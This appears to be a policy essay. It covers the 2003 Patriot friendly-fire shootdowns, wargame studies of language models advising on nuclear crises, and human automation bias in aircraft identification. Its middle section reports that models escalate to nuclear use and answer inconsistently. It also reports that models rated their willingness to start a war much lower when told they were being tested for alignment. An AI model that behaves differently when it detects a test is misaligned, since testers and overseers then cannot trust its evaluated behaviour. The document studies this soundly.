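Patriot is an air defense system that tracks objects by radar and classifies them by features such as speed and flight path. It can recommend a target to its crew or fire automatically. Early on March 23, 2003, local time, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, and killed both men aboard. The summary of the British inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, describes roughly this sequence:

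1. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably failed without its crew noticing.
2. The Patriot computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria covered such missiles from all over the world, not just those that Iraq might have had.
3. The Patriot crew could not check with the wider air defense network, because vital communications equipment was still on its way to the Gulf, as FlightGlobal reported.
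4. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and their rules allowed them to fire in self-defense, so they did.

Accounts of the incident describe the battery as operating in "autonomous mode", which meant that it was working without the network. A person still chose to fire. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet when its flight path changed.

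The second shootdown came ten days later and killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre explains that batteries were by then keeping their launchers on standby to prevent another mistake. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers readied in case the crew needed them. But the system was still set to fire automatically, so it launched as soon as they were ready, without an order to fire. In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which attacked the radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

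The official investigations did not mainly blame the battery crew that shot down the Tornado. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", following existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), a British defense minister, also told Parliament that the battery had followed its rules. But the British inquiry listed those rules among the causes, along with the classification criteria, the firing doctrine and the crew's training.

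If the crew followed bad rules, whoever wrote those rules is responsible. The published findings do not name that person. U.S. combatant commands issue rules of engagement within standing rules that the defense secretary approves, so Central Command was probably judging the crew by its own rules. The Army wrote the firing doctrine and trained the crew, while its program office and the manufacturer were responsible for the software. Congress and the White House had little reason to ask how a Patriot computer recognizes an anti-radiation missile.

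The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, blamed the design more directly. It found that Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks but not skies full of friendly aircraft. The panel wanted operators to have more control, supported by new displays and training. It also criticized Patriot for identifying friendly aircraft poorly and failing to combine data from other sensors, as SpaceNews reported.

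A very small error rate was enough to cause this. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, while Patriot batteries appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles. If the system had mistaken an aircraft for a missile on one mission in 20,000, it would have fired at about two friendly aircraft. Those two would have been 18 percent of its 11 engagements, the same friendly-fire rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. A test with a few hundred aircraft would almost certainly have missed an error that rare.

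In this case, though, testers had found the weakness years earlier. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) cites an Army briefing, obtained after the war, which said that exercises had already shown the rate of positive identification to be too low. Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's operational testing office, traced such problems to tests in the early 1990s and said that fixing them "clearly was not a priority". The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that the problem never got enough support to be fixed properly, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*. Better testing alone would not have prevented the accidents, because someone who controlled funding also had to act on the results.

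After the accidents, the Army told units in a briefing to run the systems manually and avoid operating without the network. One of its commanding generals asked for a separate study of the human side of the failures. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on that problem for decades, argues in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that automation turns operators into supervisors, a job that demands more expertise. His point is especially important because Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised defensive systems, so weapons like Patriot can avoid a senior review on the ground that a person is watching.

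### Language models in simulated crises

Patriot's software did a narrow job, but a frontier model might summarize a whole crisis and suggest what to do next. Researchers have tested such models mainly through wargames. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes an early experiment in which Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play imaginary countries. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, although peaceful actions were more common. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive and that their answers changed with the scenario. These models are now so old that the results are mainly of historical interest.

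*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a much richer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose one of 30 actions, which ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They moved at the same time, and their actions did not have to match their announced intentions.

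At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, at least one side escalated to threatening a strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
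|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The 95 percent figure that made headlines is the share of games, not decisions, that included a nuclear strike. An average game had about 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision had a 10 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, independent of the rest, about 96 percent of games would include at least one (1 − 0.9^31). The models used nuclear weapons far too readily by human standards, but most of their moves were not nuclear strikes.

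The rules of the game also encouraged escalation. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory, and a model could win by gaining enough. Nuclear-level actions also had a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident, which always made the action more severe. The online critique *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* counts 46 accidents and points out that they caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In both cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action. Payne reports this too, but the totals in the table still include those accidents.

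The effect of deadlines is more useful to model testers. In games with no deadline, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained and lost every time. When the scenario set a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won 75 percent. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne can't be sure that time pressure alone caused the change. Even so, a tester who ran only the games without deadlines would have called the model cautious.

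Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that people misunderstand what these games can reveal. Wargames are useful because they show how humans reason under pressure, which a game without human players can't do. They also offer a plausible reason for the models' aggression. Models learn from public writing about nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts rarely reach the training data.

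A simulated crisis can't show how likely a real war is, or whether a president would follow a model's advice. The models face no deaths, frightened allies or advisers who might resign. These limits are a weaker objection when a model is used for decision support. If a headquarters asks a model for options, the model's tendencies matter even if no human shares them.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) comes closer to that use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, working at CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, changed the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers, but every model chose actual use less than 2 percent of the time. The result suggests that the design of the game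 accounts for much of the difference from Payne's result, though it doesn't refute Payne's, since a single multiple-choice question has no opponent and no territory to win.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and for 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. An officer who asks only once would not see this. A program office could require the software to run each question several times and display any disagreement, which would be a small change to a default setting. Consistency alone would not make a model safe, since Gemini was the most consistent of the eight and also chose nuclear use most often. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so we don't know whether experts would be more consistent.

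Two other experiments show how easily a test can mislead. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's rating fell. The chance of success was the most important factor for 17 models without the added sentence, while civilian deaths were the most important for 12 with it.

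Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that the language a model reasons in can have a similar effect. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised a country that was already winning and whose enemy could not retaliate. It launched a nuclear strike in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt in English both times. The game was artificial because launching always guaranteed victory. Several other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

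These results suggest that the Pentagon's testers should hide the purpose of the test, vary the deadline and the wording, repeat each question, and test the finished product with the instructions its users will have. The assessment team that Congress required for such work did not exist by August 2026, so the offices buying the models and the labs selling them were left to choose the tests.

### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

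A bad recommendation does less harm if the person who receives it notices. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested this with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all of whom had attended university and were no older than 25. (Horowitz also oversaw the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09.)

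Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was sometimes wrong. The researchers looked for automation bias, which here meant switching to a wrong answer because the algorithm recommended it, and algorithm aversion, which meant rejecting its correct advice.

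In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to the algorithm's wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time, and members of the public did so 9.0 percent of the time. The rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent when counting only rounds with wrong advice and adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. At those rates, if an aid gave bad advice about 50 aircraft, a cadet would switch to the wrong answer about four times and a member of the public about nine times.

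Algorithm aversion was almost equally common among cadets (44.4 percent) and the public (45.1 percent). Both figures are probably too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the person already agreed with the algorithm and had nothing to change. The number of rounds analyzed almost exactly matches the number of easier rounds with AI advice. Aversion can still be dangerous. Kahn and colleagues blame it for the *Vincennes* disaster, saying the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian. In Kreps's slightly different account, Aegis worked as designed but the crew misread ambiguous signals under stress. In both accounts the people made the worse error, so giving a crew more control would not have been enough.

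Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training helps explain the cadets' better results. That is plausible, but the experiment can't prove it, because West Point selects its students, the cadets were better at the task in practice rounds, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. They were also students making ten decisions in a survey, and an analyst using Maven at the end of a long shift might do much worse.

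The cadets did change their answers almost twice as often when the researchers said the aid had been extensively tested (8.5 percent of the time, against 4.6 percent), a habit that training should encourage. The description made little difference to the public. The cadets' habit is sensible only if the description is true. Officers can't judge how far to trust a targeting tool if nobody has measured its error rate, or if the Pentagon doesn't share that rate with them.

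The order also matters. Participants made their own choice before they saw the algorithm's, whereas a Maven user starts with a box the software has already drawn and labeled. For the most dangerous decisions, program offices could make users commit to an answer before they see the software's, though this would slow them somewhat. Kahn and colleagues add that if people are instructed to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, the senior leaders who wrote the procedures are at fault. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had received roughly that instruction.

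### Are soldiers more cautious than politicians?

Whether elected officials should make more of these decisions depends partly on whether the military can be trusted to make them safely. The political scientist Scott Sagan was pessimistic in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of American nuclear accidents and near misses. He compared two theories of how organizations handle dangerous technology. According to one, they can run it safely if they have backups, train constantly and learn from mistakes. According to the other, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, serious accidents are bound to happen in complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly. Sagan found that the nuclear record fit Perrow's theory better.

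One of his cases comes from the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm meant to make the bases safer. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the warning into an order to launch nuclear-armed fighters, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

Sagan also argued that military organizations learn poorly from such events. The people who know most about a near miss are often those who would take the blame, so they have reason to keep quiet or describe it as proof that the safeguards worked. Patriot's history partly supports him. The Army knew for years that the system identified friendly aircraft poorly but did not fix it. However, the weakness appeared in the Army's own briefing and in official tests, so the Army neglected the problem more than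 it hid it.

Posen, whose account of innovation stresses civilian pressure, also argues that armed forces tend to prefer offense because attacking lets them choose the time and place, follow their own plan, and justify larger budgets and more independence. Sagan used this argument in the 1990s to warn that officers might favor striking a rival before it could build nuclear weapons. For AI, the argument implies that the services will want tools that find targets more than tools that double-check them. Maven's growth is consistent with this, though commanders in a war need to find targets whatever their organization prefers.

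Research on decisions to go to war portrays soldiers more favorably. In *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977), Richard Betts found that American military leaders were generally no keener than civilian advisers to start using force, but wanted to use more of it once a war had begun. In *Choosing Your Battles* (2004), Feaver and Christopher Gelpi similarly found that when more American political leaders were veterans, the United States started military disputes less often but used more force in those it did start.

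The cases from 2026 also give little reason to assume that civilians are more cautious than officers. Hegseth ordered the 30-day deadline for new models and cut the testing office's staff. American special operations officers were among those who warned that Israel's estimates of civilian numbers in Gaza were unreliable. These are only a few examples, and Israeli officers had produced the estimates. But the cases suggest that moving a decision from a general to an appointee won't make it safer if the appointee mainly rewards speed.

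Betts's distinction may be more useful than asking which group is more careful overall. Politicians have good reason to control whether a crew may fire on an ambiguous target in a crisis, because officers already in combat tend to want more freedom to use force. Testing is different, because a secretary in a hurry and a service that wants its weapon both have reasons to ignore a bad result. Aviation deals with a similar conflict of interest by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collect confidential reports of near misses. Pilots who report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The Senate's proposed repository for incidents with autonomous weapons would probably need to offer similar protection, or many crews would not report near misses.
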